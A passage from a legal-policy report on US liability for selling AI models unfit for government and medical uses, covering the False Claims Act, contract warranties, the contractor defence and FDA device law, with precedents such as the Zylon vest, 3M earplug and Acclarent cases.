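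The supplier must also act knowingly, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes an appeals court applying SuperValu (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that knowledge depends on what the supplier itself believed. A drug maker had asked the government to change a pricing rule, and the government refused. The company allegedly went on reporting prices as if the government had agreed. The court treated the request as a sign that the company knew its reading of the rule was risky. A developer would leave similar evidence if it asked the agency to relax the 0.1% limit, was refused, and then billed as though it met the limit.

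The falsehood must also be material, meaning it has a natural tendency to influence payment. In Escobar the Court called this standard demanding and said that minor breaches don't meet it. But a requirement can be material even if the contract never labels it a condition of payment. For example, the Court said, any gun supplier would realise that it matters whether the guns shoot, even if the order doesn't say so. According to K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026), courts now weigh together whether the contract expressly ties payment to the requirement, how central the requirement is to the deal, and whether officials who knew of the breach kept paying.

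A supplier that loses a False Claims Act case pays three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2024 the penalty ranged from $13,946 to $27,894. If a court found the model worthless for deciding disability claims, a developer that had billed $1 million over a year in twelve invoices would owe $3 million in damages and up to about $335,000 in penalties. A liability cap in the contract wouldn't reduce what it owed.

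Whistleblowers start most of these cases. Their suits, called qui tam suits, begin in secret so that the Department of Justice can investigate and decide whether to take over. A successful whistleblower usually gets 15% to 30% of the recovery. If the department took over the disability case and won $3.3 million, the engineer could receive 15% to 25%, or about $500,000 to $825,000. The law firm K&L Gates counts nearly 1,300 whistleblower suits in fiscal 2025, the most ever in one year. Steptoe, another law firm, reports that such suits produced $5.3 billion of that year's record $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments.

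Whistleblower suits are not an entirely secure route. The Justice Department has encouraged prosecutors to dismiss more of them (Claims Journal, *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed*, 2026). Some judges also think it is unconstitutional for private people to sue in the government's name. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected one version of that argument but left two others open (Morrison Foerster, *True Facts About False Claims*, 2026). Even if the Supreme Court ended private suits, the department could still bring its own.

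### Vests, earplugs and software

Body armour is the subject of the best-known cases in which a supplier allegedly knew its product would fail. Second Chance, a Michigan company, made bulletproof vests from Zylon, a fibre from the Japanese manufacturer Toyobo. Zylon weakened in ordinary heat and humidity. In 2002 Second Chance's founder, Richard Davis, sent his board a memo listing the company's options. One was to carry on as if nothing were wrong until a customer was killed or wounded, or someone else exposed the problem. The company kept selling the vests. In June 2003 a gunman killed a California police officer who was wearing one, and another officer was badly wounded in Pennsylvania.

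Aaron Westrick, Second Chance's research director, had urged the company to warn its customers and later became the whistleblower. The government alleged that Toyobo had published misleading data that understated the problem and encouraged other manufacturers to keep using Zylon after Second Chance withdrew some vests. In 2005, government researchers found that more than half of the used Zylon vests they tested couldn't stop bullets they were certified to stop. Toyobo paid $66 million in 2018, of which Westrick received $5 million, according to his lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. Davis gave up his interest in $1.2 million of frozen assets and paid another $125,000.

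Honeywell, which made a vest material from Zylon, allegedly had test results showing that the material degraded. In 2022 it paid only $3.35 million, after an appeals court let it subtract what other companies had already paid over the same vests.

The 3M case also relied on the supplier's own tests. The government alleged that 3M and a company it had acquired knew their combat earplugs were too short to fit properly and could loosen without the wearer noticing. The acquired company had seen poor results in 2000, before the military bought the earplugs in large numbers. A competitor, Moldex-Metric, brought the whistleblower suit, and 3M paid $9.1 million in 2018. In 2023 it agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle claims by service members who said the earplugs had damaged their hearing. The sums differ partly because the False Claims Act compensates the government for what it paid for the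 earplugs, while tort law compensates people for damage to their hearing.

Software cases have worked the same way, though for smaller sums. James Glenn, who worked for a Danish distributor of Cisco's, told Cisco in 2008 that hackers could take control of its video surveillance software. Cisco allegedly kept selling it to public bodies until 2013, and in 2019 it paid $8.6 million to the federal government and a group of states. In 2025 Illumina paid $9.8 million over the government's allegations that its gene-sequencing machines had security weaknesses and that it had falsely claimed to follow official standards. According to JD Supra's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*, the whistleblower was Erica Lenore, a former director of platform management. The law firm Constantine Cannon notes that the government pursues such cases even when no breach has occurred. A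 developer could likewise face a claim before anyone showed that a particular person had wrongly lost benefits.

Toyobo, Davis, Honeywell, 3M, Cisco and Illumina all settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The same caution applies to Aesculap, which paid $38.5 million in 2025 over knee implants. Steptoe reports allegations that the company knew for years that the implants failed too early and too often, but didn't disclose the problem or track the failures.

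### Missing tests and misleading scores

Other cases involved tests that suppliers had skipped. DRI Relays paid $15.7 million over electrical parts it sold as military grade. Its parent company had told the Defense Department that DRI hadn't run some of the required tests, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Two asphalt companies in Ohio paid $30 million in 2026, according to Gibson Dunn. The government alleged that they had skipped tests on road materials for more than a decade and submitted data copied from earlier reports, and it didn't need to show that the roads were bad.

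The closest parallel to a misleading AI benchmark is probably the Georgia Tech case. The Defense Department required contractors to score the security of the computer systems they used for its work. According to the government's complaint, a laboratory at the university never calculated a score, so the university reported one for a "campus-wide" system that didn't exist. A senior employee had allegedly warned that officials would mistake it for the overall score. A developer does something similar if an agency asks how often a model wrongly denies disability claims and the developer answers with the model's score on a medical exam, or with results from a different version than the agency will get.

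Georgia Tech's research arm fought the case and settled in 2025 for $875,000. Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* suggests that the lack of any breach may have reduced the sum by making damages harder to prove. MORSECORP, another defence contractor, had a real score, but it was wrong. According to JD Supra, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142, but it didn't correct the record until June 2023, three months after a federal subpoena. It paid $4.6 million and, unlike most of the others, admitted that it had failed to meet key requirements.

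A case about armed guards is closer to one about unfitness for a job. Triple Canopy had a contract to protect an American airbase in Iraq, which required guards who had passed a shooting test. The government alleged that many of the guards couldn't shoot accurately and that a supervisor had put false scorecards in their files. In 2017 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead, comparing guards who couldn't shoot straight to the guns that didn't shoot in the Supreme Court's example. The company settled for $2.6 million.

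### Poor work is not always fraud

A supplier that was merely careless or unlucky doesn't violate the False Claims Act by selling the government an unfit product. PubKGroup's *Substandard Work Not Necessarily False Claims Act* reports that a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a whistleblower suit over a contractor's substandard work for the Army because the whistleblowers hadn't offered enough evidence that the contractor knowingly caused false claims.

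In a 2008 case, former truck drivers said Kellogg Brown & Root had failed to maintain convoy trucks in Iraq. The appeals court treated this as a contract dispute, partly because the maintenance terms were too vague for a breach to count as a false statement. The Supreme Court made the same distinction in Escobar, saying the False Claims Act is not "a vehicle for punishing garden-variety breaches of contract".

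Liability can also depend on whether a developer describes what its model does now or promises what it will do. Detroit's reports on transport for disabled people used a 40-minute pickup window when federal rules required 30 minutes. According to Gibson Dunn, an appeals court held in April 2026 that the city's agreement to "comply with all federal laws" couldn't support a fraud claim based on false certification, because it was a promise about the future. On that reasoning, a developer that promises its model will meet the 0.1% limit is in a safer position than one that says the model already does. But if the developer knows when it signs that the model can't meet the limit, the government can argue that the promise was a lie. Some courts accept this theory, but the court in the Detroit case noted that it had never endorsed it under the act.

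AI makes these arguments somewhat harder. Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect contractors to argue that they didn't know of a model's faults because nobody fully understands how it reaches its answers. They also warn that a model may change so much before a lawsuit that nobody can examine the version the government bought. That problem is serious unless the developer keeps old versions. The argument about not knowing seems easier to answer, because a developer can know that its model wrongly denied nine claims in 3,000 without knowing why, just as Toyobo could know that Zylon weakened without fully understanding the chemistry.

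### The government's warranty and the contractor's defence

The government also has ordinary contract remedies, which don't require it to prove a lie. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal buying, has a standard clause for commercial purchases, FAR 52.212-4. In paragraph (o), the contractor warrants that what it delivers is "merchantable and fit for use for the particular purpose described in this contract". Commercial buyers have to prove that the seller had reason to know their purpose, but a federal buyer can write the purpose into the contract. If that purpose is "deciding disability claims without human review", the developer will find it hard to argue that it was selling a general-purpose writing tool.

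The warranty is weaker than it looks, partly because the parties can agree to change it. In the long-standing version of the clause, an attached software licence also takes precedence over the warranty paragraph if the two conflict, so a disclaimer in capital letters may still apply. Unless an express warranty in the contract provides otherwise, the contractor doesn't have to pay for consequential losses from defects in items the government has accepted. An agency that cares about its error limit should put the figure in the main terms and check that the licence doesn't override it.

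The government's involvement can also protect a supplier from lawsuits over injuries. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't. Justice Scalia explained that without the last condition, suppliers would have an incentive to hide risks.

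A developer that conceals its test results therefore loses this defence, and even one that discloses them may lose it under the first condition. Scalia gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number and so hasn't chosen how the hatch opens. Similarly, an agency that buys access to a standard commercial model has hardly specified how the model reads medical records. In the 3M earplug litigation, the judge rejected the contractor defence in 2020, finding that the company had designed the product without the government's specifications. The defence would fit better if the agency had dictated the training data, the instructions and the error rate. Courts disagree about how far the defence extends beyond the military.

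Boyle concerns lawsuits for injury, so it would matter more to a federal hospital's supplier than to a benefits agency's.

### Federal rules for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued its two main memos on their use of AI in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. A model that denies disability benefits qualifies. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that agencies must follow minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, an assessment of likely impact, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system,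 unless a senior official granted a waiver.

The other memo, M-25-22, covers purchases. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, it applies to solicitations issued after October 1, 2025, except those for national security, and agencies should decide at the outset whether a purchase involves high-impact AI. That decision is useful evidence later, because a developer can't say it thought errors were minor if the agency told bidders that the use was high-impact.

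Newer rules mostly concern other issues. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required agencies to update their procurement policies by March 11, 2026, so that contracts for large language models address principles on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also let staff report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then issued its own guidance in October. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" is a separate dispute. The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for much of the government, issued its own AI terms as a departure from existing regulation, before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).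 The terms took effect on October 19, 2026, and include changes that industry groups requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

The two April memos impose duties on the agency, and neither requires a developer to refuse to sell to it. An agency that follows them will still need the developer's help with testing and will probably ask for it in the contract. Any answer the developer then gives about its tests is a statement to the government, subject to the False Claims Act.

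### Three ways to sell the same model

Suppose first that the developer discloses in its bid that the model made nine wrongful denials in 3,000 cases, which suggests about 300 a year when the agency's limit is 100. The developer should give the number of cases as well as the rate, because nine errors in 3,000 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5%, or 500 people a year. The agency can reject the bid, have examiners decide the claims that the model would deny, or raise its limit to a rate the model can meet. If the agency does any of these openly, the developer has deceived nobody, and its invoices are accurate.

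The developer still needs to make sure the contract reflects what it disclosed. If the agency reads the results and signs a contract that keeps the 0.1% limit, the developer will be in breach from about the first month. A fraud claim would be weak because the agency knew, but the agency could still use its contract remedies. The developer should also disclose the results in writing to the contracting officer, who has authority to make the deal, because a remark to an official in the technology office may never reach the people who approve payment.

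Now suppose the developer hides the model's limits. It has the 3,000-case results, but in its bid it mentions only a clean demonstration on 100 claims and says that the model meets the agency's requirement. It then bills the agency every month. This is close to what happened in the earplug and vest cases. The statement about the requirement is false, the test log shows that the developer knew, and the agency's own error limit is good evidence that the error rate mattered. The engineer who ran the test has the evidence needed for a lawsuit.

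The developer's best argument might be that the government lost nothing, because the agency saves $60 on each claim, or $6 million a year. The government would answer that it paid for a model that met the limit and didn't get one. If the developer won that argument, it would owe only the penalties, between about $167,000 and $335,000.

A supplier can still limit the harm by coming forward. Larger federal contracts often require the contractor to disclose credible evidence that it has violated the act, and DRI's parent company reported the missing tests under such a clause. If a developer's new head of compliance finds the nine denials, the developer should tell the agency then, before sending another invoice.

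In the last version, the developer never runs the larger test. Its liability depends on what it says. If it claims to have tested 3,000 cases, it has lied, much as the asphalt companies allegedly did. If it says that the model meets the limit, and its statisticians know that 100 clean cases can't show this, it has probably acted with reckless disregard. If it cancelled the test because it expected a bad result, that looks like deliberate ignorance. But if it writes "we have not tested the model on disability claims", it has told the truth, and the act doesn't require it to do more. The act also doesn't punish a small company that sincerely but foolishly believes that 100 cases are enough, because a foolish belief doesn't by itself count as reckless disregard.

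### When the agency knows and pays anyway

The main difficulty in using the act against unfit AI is proving materiality. The Supreme Court said in Escobar that if the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing that the supplier violated a requirement, that is very strong evidence the requirement was not material.

Joshua Harman, a competitor of Trinity Industries, accused Trinity of changing the design of a device on the end of highway guardrails without telling the Federal Highway Administration. A jury agreed in 2014, and the judge entered a judgment of about $663 million. In 2017 the appeals court threw out the judgment, largely because the agency had heard Harman's allegations before the trial and had announced that the device remained eligible for federal money.

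Fina and Suzor see a similar problem for AI. Agencies knowingly accept some uncertainty when they buy new technology, so a court may decide that they have also accepted inaccurate output. This argument is strong if the contract has no terms on accuracy, but much weaker if it includes an accuracy figure. An agency that accepts 100 wrongful denials a year has not accepted 300, and it can't learn which figure to expect from a general notice that AI makes mistakes.

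Agencies may also have reasons to keep paying that are unrelated to whether the errors matter. Suppose the disability agency discovers the true error rate in April, after it has reassigned its examiners. It can't switch off the model without leaving thousands of people waiting, so it pays until December while it rebuilds the old office. In a 2017 case about HIV drugs made with allegedly substandard ingredients, a federal appeals court refused to treat the drugs' continued approval as decisive, because regulators might have had other reasons not to withdraw them. K&L Gates describe continued payment as one factor among several, and Gibson Dunn note that a Minnesota bill would make explicit that continued payment doesn't settle the question under that state's law.

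The agency can strengthen its case by making payment depend on the error limit, protesting in writing when it learns of the problem, demanding a fix and holding back part of the fee. The invoices it paid before April are easier to challenge than later ones because it didn't yet know about the problem.

None of this helps if the agency doesn't mind the errors. Each wrongful denial saves the government money at the claimant's expense. An agency under pressure to cut spending could read the developer's honest report, decide that 300 wrongful denials are acceptable and sign. The False Claims Act protects public money, which these denials don't put at risk. The claimants could appeal or challenge the agency's procedures in court, but they can't use the act to recover what they lost.

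### No case about an unfit model yet

As of early December 2026, no published decision under the act appears to have depended on whether an AI model was fit for its purpose. In November 2025, Fina and Suzor treated falsity, knowledge and materiality in AI contracts as questions courts had not yet answered. Whistleblower suits start under seal and can stay sealed for years, so someone may already have filed one over an unfit model.

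The most suggestive recent example is Rhombus Power, which sold the US military software that it said had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead. The company won a contract worth up to $200 million. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* cites former employees, officials, emails and military assessments to show that the company often failed to deliver what it advertised. In the summer of 2026 a former vice president sued, accusing Rhombus of mishandling classified information to make products it sold overseas look more capable than they were. Rhombus says an outside law firm found no evidence for these allegations. The report doesn't describe the suit as a False Claims Act case, and much of what it documents may turn out to be a breach of contract, an honest failure or mere sales talk. A claim to have predicted an invasion is also hard to check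 afterwards unless someone kept a dated record of the prediction and a list of the predictions that failed.

A count of wrongful denials is much easier to check, so the disability contract is a better candidate for a first case. The False Claims Act punishes concealment, so the developer can avoid becoming the defendant by disclosing the nine denials in its bid or by not bidding. If it discloses them, it still has a chance of winning the contract. If the developer should refuse an agency that has read the results and still wants the model, it must be for some reason other than the act.

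## Medical uses and the precedent of off-label devices

Medical device law can punish a supplier even if it is honest about its product's weaknesses, whereas the False Claims Act punishes suppliers that hide them. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise a device before sale, the maker can't skip that step by showing its test results to a hospital that wants the device anyway. This requirement is probably the closest thing in US law to a duty to refuse. It applies only to products intended for a medical use, so an AI developer needs to know how the FDA decides what a product is for.

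### What makers and doctors may do

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify. Simple devices such as tongue depressors mostly need no review. For a device of moderate risk, the maker usually asks the FDA for "clearance" by showing that the device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need approval, which normally requires clinical trials. In either case, the FDA authorises the device for a stated use.

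The maker of a device may not market it for off-label uses. A maker that does so is selling an "adulterated" or "misbranded" device, as Cooley's *Proceed with caution* (2024) explains. That is a crime even if the maker didn't mean to deceive anyone.

Congress has barred the FDA from interfering when a doctor decides to use a legally marketed device to treat a patient for a condition it wasn't authorised for. Such off-label use is also common with drugs, accounting for up to a fifth of prescriptions, according to research cited in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024). Getting a new use authorised takes time and money, and the maker of a cheap generic drug may never earn the money back. Many patients would go without a useful treatment if doctors had to wait for authorisation.

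The maker knows the product best but profits from every sale, so the law requires it to prove its case to the FDA. The law lets doctors decide on off-label use because they know the patient and can be sued or lose their licence for a reckless choice.

### How the FDA decides what a product is for

Even if a company never mentions a medical use, the FDA may still conclude that the company intends it. 21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use by the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say and how they design and distribute the product. It can also consider whether they know that people use the product for a purpose it is neither labelled nor advertised for.

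Reed Smith's *FDA Clarifies Evidence and Knowledge Requirements in Intended Use Final Rule* describes a sentence in an earlier version of the rule that went further. Under it, a manufacturer that knew about another use could have to provide labelling for that use. Read literally, the sentence meant that doctors' legal choices could put a manufacturer in breach. In 2021 the FDA deleted it and added that the agency will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are using the device that way.

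This proviso is narrower than its usual summary, that knowledge alone doesn't show intent. It covers only devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and only use by health care providers. A model that the FDA has never reviewed, and that people consult at home, meets neither condition. Even for an authorised device, the company's knowledge can help show intent when combined with other evidence.

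In its explanation of the 2021 rule, the FDA rejected requests to consider only promotional claims. It gave the example of a stent (a tube that holds a blood vessel open) whose size suits a different use from the one its maker states. It also listed cases in which disclaimers had failed. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic drugs as incense marked "not for human consumption", and a jury convicted the defendants. A glove maker said it didn't intend its gloves for medical procedures, but its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for that purpose.

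The worst case involved a man who sold the active ingredient of a cough medicine to people who wanted to get high. The ingredient was not a controlled substance. Five customers died in four months. After he learned of the first two deaths, he kept selling without warning anyone, and two of the later deaths were of teenagers. He received a 77-month sentence.

The FDA explains that if a firm sends doctors extra safety information to protect patients who are getting a drug for an unapproved use, the agency doesn't treat that as evidence that the firm intends the use. It would make sense to treat an AI developer's safety tests the same way. Otherwise, a developer that tested its model on stroke calls, found it unfit and told customers not to use it for triage would create evidence that it intended that use.

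The FDA also discusses software functions that a maker has built into a device but locked. The agency might not review a locked function, but the maker must get any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. A developer that technically blocks a medical use therefore has better evidence of its intentions than one that only forbids it in a usage policy.

### Acclarent, OtisMed and Caronia

Acclarent made the Stratus, a small device that surgeons placed in a patient's sinuses. The FDA cleared it for dispensing saline solution. According to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Facteau*, Acclarent had designed it to deliver Kenalog, a steroid, and its pores were the right size for that. The company asked the FDA to clear the steroid use and did not get clearance, but it marketed the device for that use anyway and trained surgeons to fill it with Kenalog.

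Prosecutors charged Acclarent's chief executive, William Facteau, and its head of sales, Patrick Fabian. In July 2016 a jury convicted them of misdemeanours but acquitted them of every other charge, including conspiracy and wire fraud, according to Judge Burroughs's *Memorandum and Order Denying Motion for Judgment of Acquittal*. The court fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000, according to FDLI's *U.S. v. Facteau*. Acclarent separately paid $18 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act.

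A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2023, holding that prosecutors could use promotional speech as evidence of a device's intended use without raising a First Amendment problem (Justia, *United States v. Facteau*, 2023). The Washington Legal Foundation, which had urged the court to reverse, objects that the jury found no false or misleading statements (WLF, *United States v. Facteau*, 2023). That objection is serious if the law's purpose is to prevent fraud, but the law is also meant to make companies test a use before they sell for it. The surgeons knew exactly what they were buying, but that didn't make the steroid use any safer.

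OtisMed sold cutting guides that help surgeons shape the bone in a knee replacement, without FDA clearance. It sold more than 18,000 of them between 2006 and 2009 for about $27.1 million, according to AORN's *FDA-Rejected Knee Replacement Device Used in Thousands of Surgeries*. On September 2, 2009, the FDA refused its application because the company had failed to show that the guides were as safe and effective as legally marketed ones (BioSpace's *OtisMed Corporation, former CEO plead guilty for distributing FDA-rejected cutting guides*).

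A week later OtisMed shipped about 218 more guides, worth roughly $330,000 at the average price. The chief executive, Charlie Chi, ordered the shipment and suggested ways for employees to hide it from the FDA, according to the Justice Department's *Former OtisMed CEO Sentenced to Two Years in Prison*. OtisMed agreed to pay more than $80 million to resolve its criminal and civil liability, according to HHS-OIG's *OtisMed Corporation and Former CEO Plead Guilty to Distributing FDA-Rejected Cutting Guides* (2014).

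The surgeons who received the guides were highly trained, but that did not make the shipments legal. Doctors are free to use a device off-label only once it is legally on the market for some other use.

United States v. Caronia (2012) supports the opposite conclusion. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful drug that the FDA had approved for symptoms of narcolepsy. The government recorded him telling a doctor about unapproved uses, including for chronic pain, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug. A federal appeals court in New York threw out the conviction, two to one. The majority held that the government could not prosecute drug companies and their representatives merely for truthful speech promoting the lawful off-label use of an approved drug. Doctors may prescribe the drug off-label, so withholding accurate information from them could worsen their decisions.

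The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. In Caronia, the majority thought that prosecutors had treated the speech itself as the crime. In Facteau, prosecutors used the speech, along with the device's design and the failed application, to help prove what the device was for. Companies still have reason to be nervous, because one court might protect a sales conversation that another would accept as evidence of a crime. Caronia is also little use to most AI developers, because it protects truthful speech about an approved product and the FDA has not approved their general-purpose models for anything.

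### Disclaimers and health chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot will answer questions about a rash, and its developer knows that people ask them but usually states that the answers aren't medical advice. Because the 2021 proviso doesn't cover unauthorised products, the FDA could treat the developer's knowledge as evidence of intended use. But it doesn't have to, and the cases in which disclaimers failed were much more extreme. Hardly any of the Duluth shop's customers used its incense as incense. People use chatbots for homework, letters and code as well as for medical questions, so a chatbot developer's disclaimer is much more believable.

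A disclaimer of medical use becomes less believable as the product becomes more medical. With ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, OpenAI lets users upload their health records and promises to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. It describes the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by two students at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that this disclaimer isn't enough. They say that if people will predictably use the product to diagnose themselves and OpenAI doesn't prevent it, the lack of safeguards is part of the design.

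This argument is partly right. The FDA may look beyond the disclaimer, and a product that reads a user's blood tests is hard to describe as general-purpose. But failing to block a use is weaker evidence than building for it. Acclarent's device had pores of the right size for a steroid. An AI developer might do the equivalent by training a model specifically on diagnoses, or by telling hospitals how accurately it diagnoses patients. A developer that advertises its model's score on a medical exam while its terms forbid medical use also weakens its disclaimer.

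European law gives more weight to what the maker says. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation define a device's intended purpose. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model without medical claims was unlikely to count as a medical device, but probably would if a company had adapted it for medical purposes or directed it towards them.

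Chatbots also raise a different off-label problem, because they may recommend unapproved uses of other companies' products. Lopez-Martinez, a researcher at Amazon, tested this with Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, in the role of a shopping assistant that sees a picture of a product label and answers a question about it. The test combined 100 question templates with 143 known off-label uses of 35 medicines to make 14,300 questions. An automated detector found off-label uses in 15.4% of the answers.

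People checked 2,000 answers and found that the detector raised some false alarms and missed some real cases. Correcting for both kinds of error gives a true rate of about 16%. This figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, because every question was about a known off-label use and the model is now several generations old.

Lopez-Martinez calls such answers "off-label promotion", which seems too strong if the developer has no stake in the medicine. A doctor might lawfully give the same advice. But if a drug company puts the model on its own website and the model recommends the company's sleeping pill for an unapproved use, the company is making a statement about its own product. Prosecutors could use that statement as evidence of intended use. A developer that knows its model does this should at least tell the drug company before the company signs a contract.

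### Software for doctors, patients and healthy people

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA explained its view of the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on January 6 and replaced with a new version on January 29. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the later version, software must meet four conditions to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines. It must support a health care professional's decision without replacing or directing it. And the professional must be able to check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

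The FDA applies these conditions less strictly in 2026 than it did under its 2022 guidance. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software may predict a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood tests, but software that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours remains a device that the FDA oversees. Urgency matters because a hurried doctor has no time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to accept its output, a tendency known as automation bias.

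General-purpose models may have trouble meeting the last condition. The FDA recommends telling doctors in plain language how the maker developed and validated the software and which data the software relied on, so that they can judge whether it suits their patients. A hospital software firm that builds on a closed model often can't get this information to pass on to doctors.

Under the same guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. This is in some tension with what Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said when the guidance came out. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* quotes him as saying that companies whose software is "simply providing information" could operate it without FDA regulation.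 According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), he also said that the agency would guard against major safety concerns but would not shut down something like ChatGPT over one inaccurate result.

Makary was probably describing what the FDA would enforce, while the guidance sets out what the law covers. A developer would be unwise to build a business that depends on the FDA not enforcing everything the law covers. By August the agency had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, and a new leader can change enforcement priorities without approval from Congress.

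The FDA regulates wellness products most lightly. Its policy, also revised in January, covers low-risk products that encourage healthy habits. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* gives the example of a smartwatch that prompts its wearer to take a walk. A watch whose maker claims that it helps treat type 2 diabetes doesn't qualify. A developer can therefore offer a fitness coach fairly freely, as long as it doesn't market the coach as a way to manage diabetes.

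### The call-ranking product as a device

The product that ranks emergency calls would probably fall outside the decision-support exclusion. Its users are dispatchers, who may not be health care professionals, and they have seconds to decide. Software outside the exclusion isn't automatically a device, because someone must still intend it for a medical purpose. But a product that works out from a caller's description whether someone is having a stroke looks very much like one intended for use in diagnosis.

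If the product is a device, the software firm may need the FDA's authorisation before selling it to the county. The firm would have to show that the product works for the people it is meant for, including Spanish speakers. Neither a letter disclosing that the model ranks one stroke in eight too low nor the county's signature accepting the risk would substitute for that evidence. Contract and negligence law both give a warned buyer's decision much more weight than device regulation does.

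The FDA has less direct authority over the developer of the underlying model. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplies the foundation model (the general-purpose model inside it). Model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA for device makers to refer to in their applications. This would let a developer share sensitive test results without giving them to every customer. But because filing would be voluntary, the developers with the worst results would have the least reason to file.

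A developer loses that distance if it tunes the model for triage and sells it to the county itself, because it is then the device's maker. The statute also prohibits causing someone else to sell an adulterated or misbranded device, so a developer takes a legal risk if its engineers help the software firm launch a product that they know lacks a required authorisation. Prosecutors would have an easier case if the developer also profited from each call.

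The discussion paper assesses risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from software that only informs a doctor to software that is fully autonomous. If the rankings go straight into the ambulance queue, the county's system is close to the highest risk on both measures. But Covington points out that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each level of risk would require, or when software counts as a device.

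*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a "competency-based" approach that the FDA is considering, modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A device would first take standard tests and then have to be shown to work in conditions closer to practice. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. The county could do this fairly cheaply by ranking live calls for three months, hiding the rankings from dispatchers and comparing them afterwards with what the hospital found.

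The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but been reluctant to make it. Caution seems right for emergency calls, where monitoring would reveal missed strokes only after the fact. The trade is more attractive for software that drafts letters for a doctor to correct.

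### How far the analogy goes

For developers outside medicine, the most useful lesson from device law is that a seller's conduct can reveal a product's purpose. A usage policy may forbid high-stakes decisions, but the developer can't sensibly rely on it if its sales staff visit benefits offices and its engineers write prompts for denying claims. Device law also puts the burden of proof on the seller. The lack of proof that the steroid use was dangerous did not entitle Acclarent to sell its device for that use. This report earlier proposed essentially the same rule for high-stakes uses.

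The protection for makers that merely know about off-label use is much harder to transfer to AI. It makes sense for devices because a licensed doctor stands between the device and the patient, and that doctor has examined the patient, owes them a duty of care and can choose something else. Drug makers can rely on doctors to pass on warnings for the same reason. A county manager who buys a ranking system has never met the callers and is choosing for all of them at once. Someone using a chatbot alone at home has no doctor in between. Makary suggested that people who look up a symptom with an AI tool can discuss it with their doctor, but this doesn't protect people who use the tool to decide that they needn't see one. That is a real worry given how badly people did with chatbots in the Oxford study.

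The doctor's presence can also reassure regulators too much. If a hospital gives a doctor forty AI recommendations an hour to approve, the doctor is closer to the lone night dispatcher than to someone choosing a treatment.

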